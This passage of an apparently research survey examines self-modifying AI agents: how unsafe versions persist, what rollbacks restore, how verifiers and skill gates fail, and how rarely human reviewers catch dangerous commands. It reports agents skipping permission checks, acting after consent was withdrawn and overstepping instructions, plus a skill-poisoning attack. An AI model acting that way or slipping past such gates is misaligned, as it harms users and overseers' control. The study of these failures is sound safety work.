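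The best agent in the archive also stayed the best. It had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 results would have had to change to overturn its lead. Ding and colleagues point out that their result doesn't show what would happen in a close contest. They also didn't rerun the search itself, where a few changed scores might have led to different parents being selected.

So a score becomes unreliable mainly when the tasks or the rules change, and its age matters much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which rules each score was measured under and rechecking candidates when a relevant rule changes. This seems like a sensible step that takes little extra work.

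Researchers in evolutionary search had already encountered this problem. In *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2024) studied archives in an environment that changes at unknown times. Retesting everything after a change keeps the archive most accurate but requires the most testing. They tried retesting a sample weighted towards the oldest entries, or only the entries that a new solution was about to replace. They took any difference from a recorded result as a sign that the environment had changed. This works when tests have no random error, as they assumed. An agent's scores are noisy, so operators would have to allow for some variation to avoid constant false alarms.

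Choosing a version to run may require even less retesting. Operators could retest archived versions in order of their old scores and stop at the first one that passes the current tests, though it may not be the best.

Some recent systems already include parts of this approach. *SkillNEO* (2026) retests the incumbent during the search and can derive new versions from a child without accepting that child for deployment. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests the current and edited versions on the same items, partly because the best stored score tends to be too high by luck. This paired testing lowered the regression rate in 19 of 20 settings and left it unchanged in the other.

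None of these methods helps if the tests are out of date. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues introduced the new tests together with the new rule. Outside a laboratory, somebody first has to notice that permission now depends on a grant further up and write a test for it. Until then, the unsafe program will get the same perfect result whenever it is retested.

### When every candidate fails

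An unsafe version can stay in use even if the rules never change and every score is current. The reason lies in what the system does when no candidate passes. Let $w_{g-1}$ be the incumbent before generation $g$, and let $A_g$ be the set of versions that pass the gate, out of the incumbent and its two children. The usual rule for choosing the next version in use, $w_g$, is

$$w_g=\begin{cases}\text{the best version in } A_g & \text{if } A_g \text{ is not empty,}\\ w_{g-1} & \text{if } A_g \text{ is empty.}\end{cases}$$

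The second line keeps the incumbent after a rejection, a natural default that current systems use in various forms. The system in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) leaves an agent's original skill unchanged if the gate rejects an update, and *ESCROW* (2026) retains its baseline if no candidate passes. This is harmless as long as the incumbent is sound. If the incumbent has failed the same tests as its children, the system keeps running it even though the test results show that it is faulty.

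Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on 42 programs that had become unsafe in earlier runs. GPT and Sonnet each made one attempt to fix every program, proposing two repairs per attempt. Both repairs failed in 14 of the 84 attempts (6 by GPT and 8 by Sonnet). In all 14, keeping the incumbent left the unsafe program running, while restoring the founder ended the failure.

If the founder is correct, that result follows from the rules. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows how often the choice arises. Even with strong models, one attempt in six produced no usable repair.

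A known failure can last much longer with a weaker model. In a follow-up, the researchers started 198 runs from correct programs and kept the incumbent after every rejection. Full testing began at generation 4. From then on, an unsafe program was in use in 346 generations. In each of these, the gate had rejected the program and both children had also failed, so the same code ran again. Qwen was the editor in 345 of the 346.

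The stronger models ended with correct programs, but Sonnet's might have done some damage first. Its programs were unsafe at some point in 39 of its 66 runs, nearly always before full testing began, though all 66 runs ended with fully correct programs. Testing only the final versions would have revealed nothing wrong. GPT's programs stayed correct throughout.

When the version in use fails, a system can restore the founder, pause, or return to a stored version that passes the current tests, which Zhang and colleagues call *validated rollback*. *Mi-Memory* (2026) describes a rule that instead restores the best version ever accepted if the one in use scores too far below it. This works well for a sudden loss of ability. But if the best score dates from before a change in the rules, the restored version might be just as unsafe as the one it replaces.

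### Which version to repair from

A system can run one version while the model edits another. Zhang and colleagues used the same 42 unsafe programs to compare repairing the failed version with making a new edit of the founder. Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder had produced the failures, and each worked on its own failures for six generations. GPT and Sonnet worked on all 42. In both conditions, the system kept the incumbent if nothing passed.

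| Model writing the edits | Unsafe at the end, edits to the failed version | Unsafe at the end, edits to the founder |
|---|---|---|
| The three original models | 14 of 42 | 1 of 42 |
| GPT | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Sonnet | 1 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

The difference is large for the original models. Starting from the founder gave a better result for 13 programs and a worse one for none. Most of the difference came from Qwen. Devstral repaired its programs from either starting point, and starting from the founder was hardly necessary for GPT and Sonnet.

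A likely explanation is that repairing a failed program is harder than editing a correct one, because the model has to find what is missing and not just avoid breaking what works. In one recorded case, the failed program checked a user's stored consent for scope, remaining uses and expiry, but not whether the consent still belonged to the current state. It carried out four requests, two of them after the user had withdrawn consent. The repair added a single comparison and raised the cost of those four requests from 16 units to 50, because the program now asked the user each time.

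The faulty code may also have steered weaker models back to the same mistake. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, found something like this in ordinary programming. Most of the models they tested lost 60–80% of their ability to fix a failed program within two or three attempts. In another test, nine models had six attempts at each problem, and at a chosen point the researchers cleared the conversation and restarted the model from the problem statement. This raised the final score in 16 of 18 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, though several of the other gains were only a point or two. The models are old, and the problems were short exercises. A fresh start also gives the model no working program to build on, whereas the founder provides one.

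Returning to the founder for every edit discards whatever later versions had learned, and protection doesn't require it. When the original models edited the failed version while the founder ran in its place until a repair passed, the version in use was correct in all 252 generations, compared with 140 when the failed version stayed in use until then.

### What the safeguards cost

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on useful improvement by running 288 sets of matched histories for 12 generations. The histories started from correct founders and covered the three original models and all four kinds of task. The table shows the results under instructions to lower cost. Savings are relative to the founder and leave out the cost of testing.

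| Rule | Unsafe at the end (of 288) | Fully correct at the end | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current version | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The 17-point difference between the first row and validated rollback overstates the saving lost by keeping programs safe, because some of the extra saving came from skipping required checks. In the consent task, 60 of the 61 changes from a safe to an unsafe program under the first rule also increased the saving.

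Blocking unauthorised actions prevented harm without making the programs correct. In 35 histories, the final program was safe but failed to do some of its permitted work.

Testing adds to the bill, and how much depends on how long each version stays in use. Suppose each version handles $B$ batches of ordinary work before the next one replaces it. The total cost of running and testing, as a fraction of the cost of running the founder, then has the form

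$$R(B)=a+\frac{v}{B},$$

where $a$ is the average running cost and $v$ is the cost of testing, measured in batches of the founder's work. For validated rollback, Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 0.648 at 100 batches and 0.618 at 10,000. These figures imply that $a$ is about 0.62 and $v$ about 3, so validated rollback pays for itself after roughly eight batches per version. With only one batch, the total would be more than three times the founder's cost. Full testing from the start comes out slightly cheaper, with ratios of 0.628 and 0.604, and breaks even at about six batches.

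Testing is therefore a minor expense for an agent that changes itself occasionally and does a lot of work in between. For one that rewrites itself after every few jobs, testing could cost more than the improvements save. The calculation also leaves out the fees for the model that writes the edits and the labour cost of writing tests, which may well be the largest expense.

### What the study takes for granted

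All these results depend on a correct founder, explicit rules and tests that people can trust. The researchers could provide all three because the programs were short and the tasks narrow. A general coding agent has no complete list of rules, and its founder may already be faulty, as AFlow's was.

The language model that wrote the edits also stayed the same throughout, and the programs couldn't alter the tests or the archive. The results may therefore not carry over to hyperagents, which rewrite their own method of improvement.

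Zhang and colleagues also tried a more realistic setting, customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, and found no sign that self-modification made things worse. After a customer withdrew permission, the agents proposed an unauthorised change in 63 of 672 tests at the start and in 57 after six generations. So the study gives good evidence about what happens to a failure once it exists, but not about how often ordinary agents develop one.

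It also provides little evidence about objective drift. The failures concern limits that an agent should respect, so they are closer to drift than a broken file editor is. But in the delegation task the rules changed suddenly while the program stayed the same, and in all the tasks an explicit test could reveal the failure. Validated rollback would not have caught the skipped permission checks in the invented lineage, because no test covered them.

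### A detector that found nothing

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more abrupt failure. The researchers' system, Pythia, repeatedly rewrote the prompt that a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, used to look for a symptom in doctors' notes. Pythia revised its prompts using 200 notes, and the researchers checked the results on another 200. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of the notes, chest pain in 12%, and brain fog from Long COVID in only 3%.

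*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a detector finds. For brain fog, it swung between 1.0 and 0.0 over seven iterations, reaching zero twice. Both times the detector's accuracy was still 95–97%, because a detector that always answers "no" is right about every patient without the symptom. Each set of notes had only about six cases, so a small change in wording could gain or lose a large share of them. The swings were milder for the more common symptoms, but the last prompt was still worse than the first.

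Pythia already had a simple form of rollback. If a new prompt did worse than the previous one, the system went back one step and tried again. This didn't prevent the swings. Cagan and colleagues then tried two other remedies and compared them by F1 score. This score combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and is zero if the detector finds no cases.

| Symptom | Guiding agent | Best earlier iteration |
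|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The guiding agent watched the process and redirected it whenever the results stopped improving. For brain fog, it produced the highest score on the notes used for improvement, 0.47, but found nothing in the other notes. The alternative was to let all seven iterations finish and then select the one that scored best on the notes used for improvement. This avoided the collapse, but it selected iteration 1 for all three symptoms, so the six later iterations were wasted. For brain fog, iteration 2 would have scored 0.44 on the other notes, but about six cases were too few to show that in advance.

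Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the group's own summary, draws a general lesson: "Let it run, then pick the best outcome." That is good advice for a prompt tested on stored notes, where a bad iteration harms nobody, but it would be poor advice for an agent that acts on live systems while it modifies itself. Sonnet's programs all ended up correct too, but more than half of the runs had included unsafe programs along the way.

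This is evidence about collapse, not drift. Pythia's task and the limits on what it could do never changed. It lost the ability to detect a symptom, and the F1 score then fell to zero. Selecting an earlier iteration worked because the researchers chose by a score that reflected the loss. If they had chosen by accuracy, they might have picked a detector that found nothing.

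## Experiments on reversal: what a rollback restores

Developers use the word "rollback" for three operations. A *full restore* puts back a complete snapshot and removes every later change, good or bad. A *deletion* removes one faulty part and leaves the rest of the current version alone. A *written undo* is a new change, usually written by a language model, meant to cancel an earlier one.

In the invented lineage, the edit behind version 4 made the agent carry approvals from one session to the next. Suppose someone notices this when version 6 is in use. A full restore of version 3 removes the edit and the 11 points of ability gained since. A deletion removes only the lines that save approvals, which works if versions 5 and 6 don't depend on those lines. A written undo might be an instruction to treat every session as new, while the old approvals stay on file.

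### Undoing one change and keeping the next

Sah and colleagues compared the three operations on 300 tasks. In each task, they changed an agent's setup, made a second, legitimate change, and then tried to undo the first without losing the second.

| Method | Successes when the second change was elsewhere | Successes when it was in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Full restore | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
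| Putting back saved copies of only the values that the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Undo procedure written by a language model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

A full restore fails these tasks by definition, because it always loses the second change. Saving the values affected by the first change makes it possible to remove that change cleanly. This worked every time when the two changes touched different parts, but failed almost half the time when they touched the same part, such as one ordered list of filters. Each task had only one later change, so reversal is probably harder in a lineage with dozens.

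The undos the model wrote never succeeded where the saved values failed. Often the model had no suitable operation to write. Sah and colleagues gave it four standard kinds of feedback on the 197 faulty undos from their main experiment, and it repaired none of them. It repaired 180 after they gave it more operations, including one for restoring the order of a list.

A language model can also carry out a deletion. *AutoSaddler* (2026) instructs a coding agent to find the edit that caused a regression and remove only the harmful lines. This preserves more progress than a full restore, but the result depends on the model finding every harmful line.

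Instructing an agent to ignore what came later is probably the weakest form of written undo. *ChronoMem* tested agents that had taken in a long series of conversations and were then asked to go back to an earlier point. On one benchmark, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.8% of questions correctly when told only to disregard later information, and 53.8% when the system restored a snapshot of its memory. The system picked exactly the right snapshot only about a third of the time. A current model would follow the instruction better, but the later memories would remain and could influence it.

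### Faults that later skills inherit

Deleting a faulty part raises a further problem if the agent has already learned from it. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that writes down what it learns as short skills in ordinary language. After each round of tasks, the agent adds its new skills to a pool, and the whole pool goes into its prompt for the next round. Its language model's weights never change.

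The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of difficult command-line work that a program scores. The researchers used 50 of its 89 tasks for the agent to learn from, 14 for a gate, and the other 25 for a final test.

Without the gate, every new skill entered the pool. The agent solved 48% of its 50 learning tasks in round 1, with 35 skills, and 62% in round 3, with 105. Its success rate then fell to 52%, and to 50% in round 5, with 179 skills. With three hand-written skills and no learning, the agent solved 46%.

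Shang and colleagues identified eight harmful skills in the final pool and deleted them. They also tried deleting the *descendants* of those skills, meaning later skills derived from them. This required a record of which skills had influenced which, and ordinary skill libraries don't keep one.

| Pool of skills | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Round 3 | 62.3% |
| Round 5 | 50.0% |
| Round 5 without the eight harmful skills | 51.7% |
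| Round 5 without those skills and their descendants | 56.7% |

The researchers report that deleting the faulty skills recovered 17% of the loss, a figure calculated from rounded scores (2 of 12 points). The unrounded scores give 14%. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program git led to two more skills in the next round, for merging and rebasing. Deleting the original skill left those two in place, and the agent kept failing four of the seven git tasks in the final test set.

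Shang and colleagues express the problem as an inequality. Let $M$ be the pool, $s$ a faulty skill, $\operatorname{desc}(s)$ its descendants, and $R$ the success rate with a given pool. The backslash means "without". Then

$$R\big(M\setminus\{s\}\big)\;<\;R\big(M\setminus(\{s\}\cup\operatorname{desc}(s))\big).$$

In words, deleting only the faulty skill $s$ leaves the agent worse off than deleting it together with its descendants. According to the paper, this holds whenever at least one descendant has inherited the flaw, but that condition is too weak. The paper counts any skill that the agent wrote with $s$ in its prompt as a descendant, which in this design means every skill from later rounds. If $s$ dates from round 1, deleting it and all its descendants would leave at most 34 skills, and the round 1 pool of 35 scored only 48%. The inequality therefore holds only if the descendants together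 do more harm than good.

The measured recovery is also very uncertain. The agent attempted each of the 50 tasks three times, so 1.7 points is a difference of two or three attempts out of 150. Even the 12-point decline is uncertain, because the 95% interval around each round's score was about 30 points wide. The git example is better evidence than the percentages that later skills can inherit a fault.

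### What a full restore would have recovered

Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible and say that no later operation can bring back the state before the decline. Deletion could not do so in their experiment, but a full restore could have, because the skills are text and the model's weights had not changed. Putting back the round 3 pool would have removed every descendant written since and returned the score to about 62%, apart from chance variation.

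A rollback would have discarded the 74 skills from rounds 4 and 5. The agent scored higher on average without them, though a few were probably useful. A rollback loses more when a fault spreads while ability is still rising, as in the invented lineage.

A full restore can also bring back the original fault. The faulty git skill dates from round 3, so the round 3 snapshot probably contains it, and an agent that resumed from there could write similar descendants again. It would be better to restore round 3 and then delete the git skill before any other skill has drawn on it. This requires an archive and knowing which skill is faulty, but not a record of that skill's descendants.

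In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to summaries, cached results and skills when someone deletes or corrects the information behind them. In six existing memory systems, 70–94% of the affected items stayed in use. Their own system uses a complete record of what influenced each item to withdraw every affected item before attempting any repair. It could rebuild only about 5–45% of the repairable items in a form that passed its checks, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change. Even with perfect records, removing inherited faults can therefore mean losing most of what the agent built on them.

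### A gate before a skill takes effect

Shang and colleagues conclude that the agent should test skills before using them. In their design, a new skill enters the prompt, and so the context for writing later skills, only after it passes two gates.

The first gate examines each skill alone. A program checks its format. The agent then attempts the 14 gate tasks with and without the skill, and the skill passes this step if adding it doesn't lower the score. Finally, a language model checks the skill for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.

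The second gate checks for skills that are harmless alone but conflict with one another. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the skill that raises the joint score most, stopping when no remaining skill improves it. This doesn't guarantee the best possible set, but trying every combination of 15 skills would take more than 32,000 tests.

The gated agent improved in every round, from 52% to 72%. It finished 10 points above the ungated agent's best round, with 37 skills instead of 179. Removing the with-and-without test lowered the final score to 62%, and removing the second gate lowered it to 64%. Removing the format check or the language model's review lowered it by only 2 and 4 points respectively, a difference of one or two tasks.

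These scores are for the tasks the agent learned from, and the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. On the 25 untouched tasks, the gated pool raised the score from 32% to 44%, but the paper gives no overall score for the ungated pool on those tasks. On 200 simpler command-line tasks from another benchmark, the gated pool scored 69.0%, the ungated pool 65.5% and the three hand-written skills 57.5%. The ungated pool, though supposedly contaminated, was still clearly better than the three hand-written skills.

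The gate also rejects harmless skills. One chance failure among 14 tasks lowers the score by 7 points, enough for the gate to reject a skill that has no effect. This may be why the gated agent was 2 points behind in round 2.

The gate's with-and-without test needs no language model as a judge, which is partly why Shang and colleagues describe the gate as cheap, but the agent taking the test runs on one. If it proposes 35 skills a round, as the ungated agent did, trying each one once on 14 tasks takes 490 runs, compared with 150 for the learning itself. With the smaller pool, the agent uses about a fifth fewer tokens (units of text) on each later task, so the testing is worthwhile for an agent that will do a great deal of work with the same skills.

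The gate mainly defends against capability regression. A skill that tells the agent to skip permission checks would probably pass the with-and-without test, and only the language model's review might reject it.

### A stored copy and a rewritten one

In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) directly tested whether a rollback restores an agent's old behaviour. They work for Uniphore, whose platform automatically improves the agents it hosts, so they have a commercial interest in letting some changes go live without human involvement. But they also report serious faults in their own gate.

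The researchers tested an agent that handled airline customers in a simulation with 50 tasks. They changed its prompt, undid the change, and counted how many tasks had the same outcome, pass or fail, as before the change. Both the agent and the simulated customer vary from run to run, so even an unchanged agent matched its earlier outcomes on only 95% of the 20 test tasks.

Restoring the stored prompt also gave 95%, as expected, since the restored prompt was identical to the original. This result is a baseline for the alternative, in which the researchers hid the old prompt and had a language model write an undo. Its three attempts matched the original outcomes on 75%, 83% and 90% of 30 training tasks. An unchanged agent matched its own outcomes on 98%, about 16 points above the average of the three attempts.

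The three undos were close rewrites of one another, so they are nearly a single example. The gate also rejected all three, so none would have gone into use. A different outcome isn't necessarily worse, and the undos' slightly lower pass rates could be due to chance. But an operator who wants the old agent back can't rely on a model to reconstruct it.

Keeping the old version also lets an operator restore it without a new verdict, whereas an edit written to undo a mistake must pass the same gate that let the mistake through.

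Wang and Qi also measured what happened while a change was in use. They deployed three approved prompt changes, one at a time, on all 50 tasks. The changes altered about 25% of outcomes, compared with 8% for an unchanged agent, so about 17% of outcomes changed beyond normal variation. (This is a share of tasks. It has no connection with the 17% of lost performance in Shang and colleagues' experiment.)

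Twenty outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average score hardly moved. With real customers, a rollback would restore the old behaviour for the next customer, but it would not undo the different results that earlier customers had already received.

### How far to trust the verdict

A *verifier* is the program or language model that judges whether an agent has done a task properly, and a gate relies on its verdicts. Wang and Qi measure *verifier strength* by how well those verdicts agree with a trusted reference. They use the Matthews correlation,

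$$\sigma=\frac{ab-cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of correct passes, $b$ of correct fails, $c$ of wrong passes and $d$ of wrong fails. Perfect agreement gives 1. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 by convention, however often it is right.

One language-model judge assessed 80 attempts at the airline tasks. It correctly passed 30 and correctly failed 38, but wrongly passed 4 and wrongly failed 8, which gives a strength of 0.70. All four wrong passes came from repeated attempts at one task, and the eight wrong fails came from two tasks. With so few independent errors, the true strength could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.

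A verifier can also fail completely without an error message. Before retraining a model, Uniphore's platform used a language model to score the variety of the training examples, with instructions to penalise sets dominated by one task. In the setting the company actually used, the scorer gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or five-sixths, and the check had seemed to work because it always returned a score.

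The same thing happened in 9 of 37 settings, all with the smallest of three judge models. That model was the judge in 33 of the 37 settings, but the two larger models did respond to the imbalance when given identical inputs. Wang and Qi recommend testing a judge by removing the information it is supposed to use and checking whether its score changes. They fixed the fault by replacing the general instruction with a numerical limit.

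Wang and Qi had less success in showing that weaker verifiers choose worse changes. They reversed a random share of the reference verdicts and used the result to pick the best of eight candidate agents. As verifier strength fell from 1 to 0, the loss from a bad choice rose to 6.7 percentage points, but the trend was not statistically significant ($p=0.23$). The candidates were too similar for the choice to matter much, and they used only 20 test tasks when they estimate they needed about 220. Accurate verdicts would still probably lead to better choices than random ones when the candidates differ substantially.

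### Which changes need a person

Wang and Qi derive a rule from these two measures. A change may go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version, and has measured the verifier's strength and found it above a minimum. If either measurement is missing, the platform records a refusal and waits for a person. The rule does not assess that person's reliability.

On Uniphore's platform, edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills can go live automatically. Changes to a model's weights need approval, even though the platform keeps the old weights, because the language-model judge that verifies the changes can fail silently.

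The rule is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't settle how strong a verifier must be to avoid doing harm, which is the hardest number to set. That threshold varied between 0.41 and 0.56, depending on how many runs the gate averaged. Wang and Qi also suggest a separate limit on wrong passes, since only those let a bad change through. Showing with 95% confidence that a verifier wrongly passes at most 5% of failures would require testing it on about 59 different failed tasks with no wrong passes.

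Shang and colleagues' results suggest that, to roll back skills, a platform would have to keep the whole skill pool from each point in time. Restoring the old text of one skill does not change later skills that drew on it.

The rule also detects objective drift only as well as the reference verifier does. Wang and Qi give the example of an agent that cancels bookings without asking the customer. Their reference verifier mostly compares the final state of the database with the correct one. An agent that cancels the right booking without asking leaves the same database as one that asks first, so a verifier could match this reference perfectly and still miss the failure to ask.

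The rule also does not limit what a changed agent can do before someone undoes the change. A prompt edit counts as reversible even if the agent can issue refunds. Operators would benefit from adding a condition about what the agent can do. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible effects before a change goes live and applying stricter controls to them.

### Actions outside the agent

A restored agent can make matters worse because it has no record of what it did after the snapshot. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks an outside service for a new access credential and fails before recording the answer. A rollback accurately restores the agent's state from before the request, but the service has already issued the credential. The agent asks again, and now two credentials exist, one of which it has no record of. The same sequence could send a payment twice.

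Frequent snapshots reduce how much of its own work an agent loses in a rollback, and they needn't slow it down much. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot after every tool call. On nine system-administration tasks, it added about 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for heavier, conventional snapshots.

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo an action outside the system, but operators can sometimes *compensate* for it by taking a further action that offsets it, such as refunding a mistaken charge. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation where compensation isn't possible. A sent email belongs in the last group, as does much of what robots do. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point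 out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that restoring a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has damaged.

Practice seems to be well behind these proposals. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using recovery functions in real agent systems. Only 19 described a full recovery, and only one rollback report in 15 did. None of the 26 coding-agent products in the study offered a way to compensate for outside effects. People probably write about failures more often than routine successes, so the true success rate may well be higher. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and none of the works reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required.

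### What a complete reversal has to cover

Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that a recovery should follow a fault everywhere it has spread. They cite an attack in which 80% of the harmful effects carried by skills persisted after the original malicious records were deleted. The table takes their list of places to check and applies it to the approvals that version 4 of the invented agent began to save.

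| Where the fault may remain | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A saved approval, and a summary that mentions it | Restoring the whole memory, including summaries and search indexes |
| Skills and workflow rules | A clean-up skill that the agent wrote while it had the approval | Restoring the whole pool, or tracing and withdrawing descendants |
| Permissions | An access token that the agent obtained by citing the approval | Revoking the token at the service that issued it |
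| Copies | Another agent that read the approval in a shared file | Correcting the shared file and the other agent |
| Actions already taken | A customer's deleted backup | Compensation, if any is possible |

A full restore from before version 4 fixes the first two rows at once, provided the snapshot includes the memory and every skill. It does not fix the other three, which need people or programs with access to other systems.

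Chen and colleagues advise operators to take suspect items out of use and record where they came from before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find other copies. Afterwards, operators should recreate the original incident's conditions and see whether the fault returns. A period without faults is weak evidence of recovery, since a faulty skill does no harm until a task uses it. Some copies may also be in places the operators can't inspect, so Chen and colleagues would limit any claim of recovery to the descendants that someone has found and tested.

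## Studies of human review: what reviewers catch and what stopping costs

Wang and Qi's rule for when a change needs approval leaves the riskiest changes to a person, but it doesn't indicate how often that person would notice a fault. The closest measurements come from studies of programmers who supervise ordinary coding agents or review the agents' code.

### One dangerous request among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the most direct test. In manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

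Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automatic check, in which a language model judges each command, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The overlap between the testers' refusals and the automatic blocks can be calculated from the published figures.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so putting a person behind the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

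Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and people guarding their own work may well check more carefully. But the gap is very large, and the command was much easier to recognise as dangerous than most edits that weaken a safety rule.

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission requests in real use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. These rates are weak evidence of carelessness because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

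A more useful figure is the 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans that the same users reject. Many of these rejections must be about preference rather than danger. Still, plans come up less often than permission requests, and they concern what the user wants, which the user knows best. A human checkpoint is probably more effective if it presents a few substantial decisions rather than many small ones.

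*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of these cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

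Users also loosen the rules, so permission checks can disappear without any edit to the agent. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Versions 2 and 3 of the invented lineage made much the same change to their own code.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, and its data are self-reported.

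In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they checked more carefully when a request was risky or unexpected. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a similar habit in usage records. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. This is a sensible way to catch a sudden fault, but it works poorly against objective drift, where each version behaves so much like the last that nothing looks unusual.

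An earlier version of the automatic check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Chen and colleagues describe the same widening of a permission. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

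### Planted bugs and plausible code

Reviewing an agent's edit to itself is more like reviewing code than answering a permission request. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four short pieces of code, three of which contained two or four planted bugs. The researchers randomly labelled the code's author as having used AI or not, and as either a junior or a very senior engineer.

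The AI label made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author. They rated the same code about 0.15 standard deviations higher when it carried a senior engineer's title. Some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one. The study compared ratings and numbers of comments, so it doesn't give the share of bugs that people found.

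The effect of seniority is small, but a similar effect could matter along a lineage. After 40 successful edits, an agent has a track record, and each new edit comes with a higher score. A reviewer might give the 41st edit the benefit of the doubt for the same reason engineers gave it to a senior colleague. This is speculation, because nobody in the experiment reviewed a series of edits.

A trial by Singh and colleagues, summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the decision at a human checkpoint. In the trial, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision, and some of the revisions were wrong. Labelling the revision as human or AI work again had no clear effect, but more complex code led developers to accept more of the wrong revisions. Reviewers may therefore miss more errors in an agent's code as the agent adds tools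 and rules, which tends to make the code more complex.

Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they were much stricter with AI-written code. 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if they had doubts they couldn't resolve, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. The experiments showed little of this extra strictness, though they used short pieces of code and nobody had to maintain the result. Records from real projects partly support the survey. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code.

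A reviewer who has only the code cannot see some faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small functions with one planted bug each. The reviewers caught every textbook error, such as a loop that stops one step early. Other bugs broke a convention from outside the code. One function calculated part-year insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year when the proper method uses the actual number of days. Detection of these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was.

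These reviewers were language models, but a person who doesn't know the insurance rule would have the same problem. "Ask before deleting files" is also a convention from outside the code. An edit that stops the agent asking looks like an ordinary speed improvement unless the reviewer remembers the rule. A written list of protected behaviours, kept beside the edit, would probably help human reviewers as much as automatic ones.

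### When changes arrive faster than reviewers can read

Reviewers may not have time to look for faults they could catch. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

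The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of changes, with the early-2025 volume set to 100.

| What people did with a change | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
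|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

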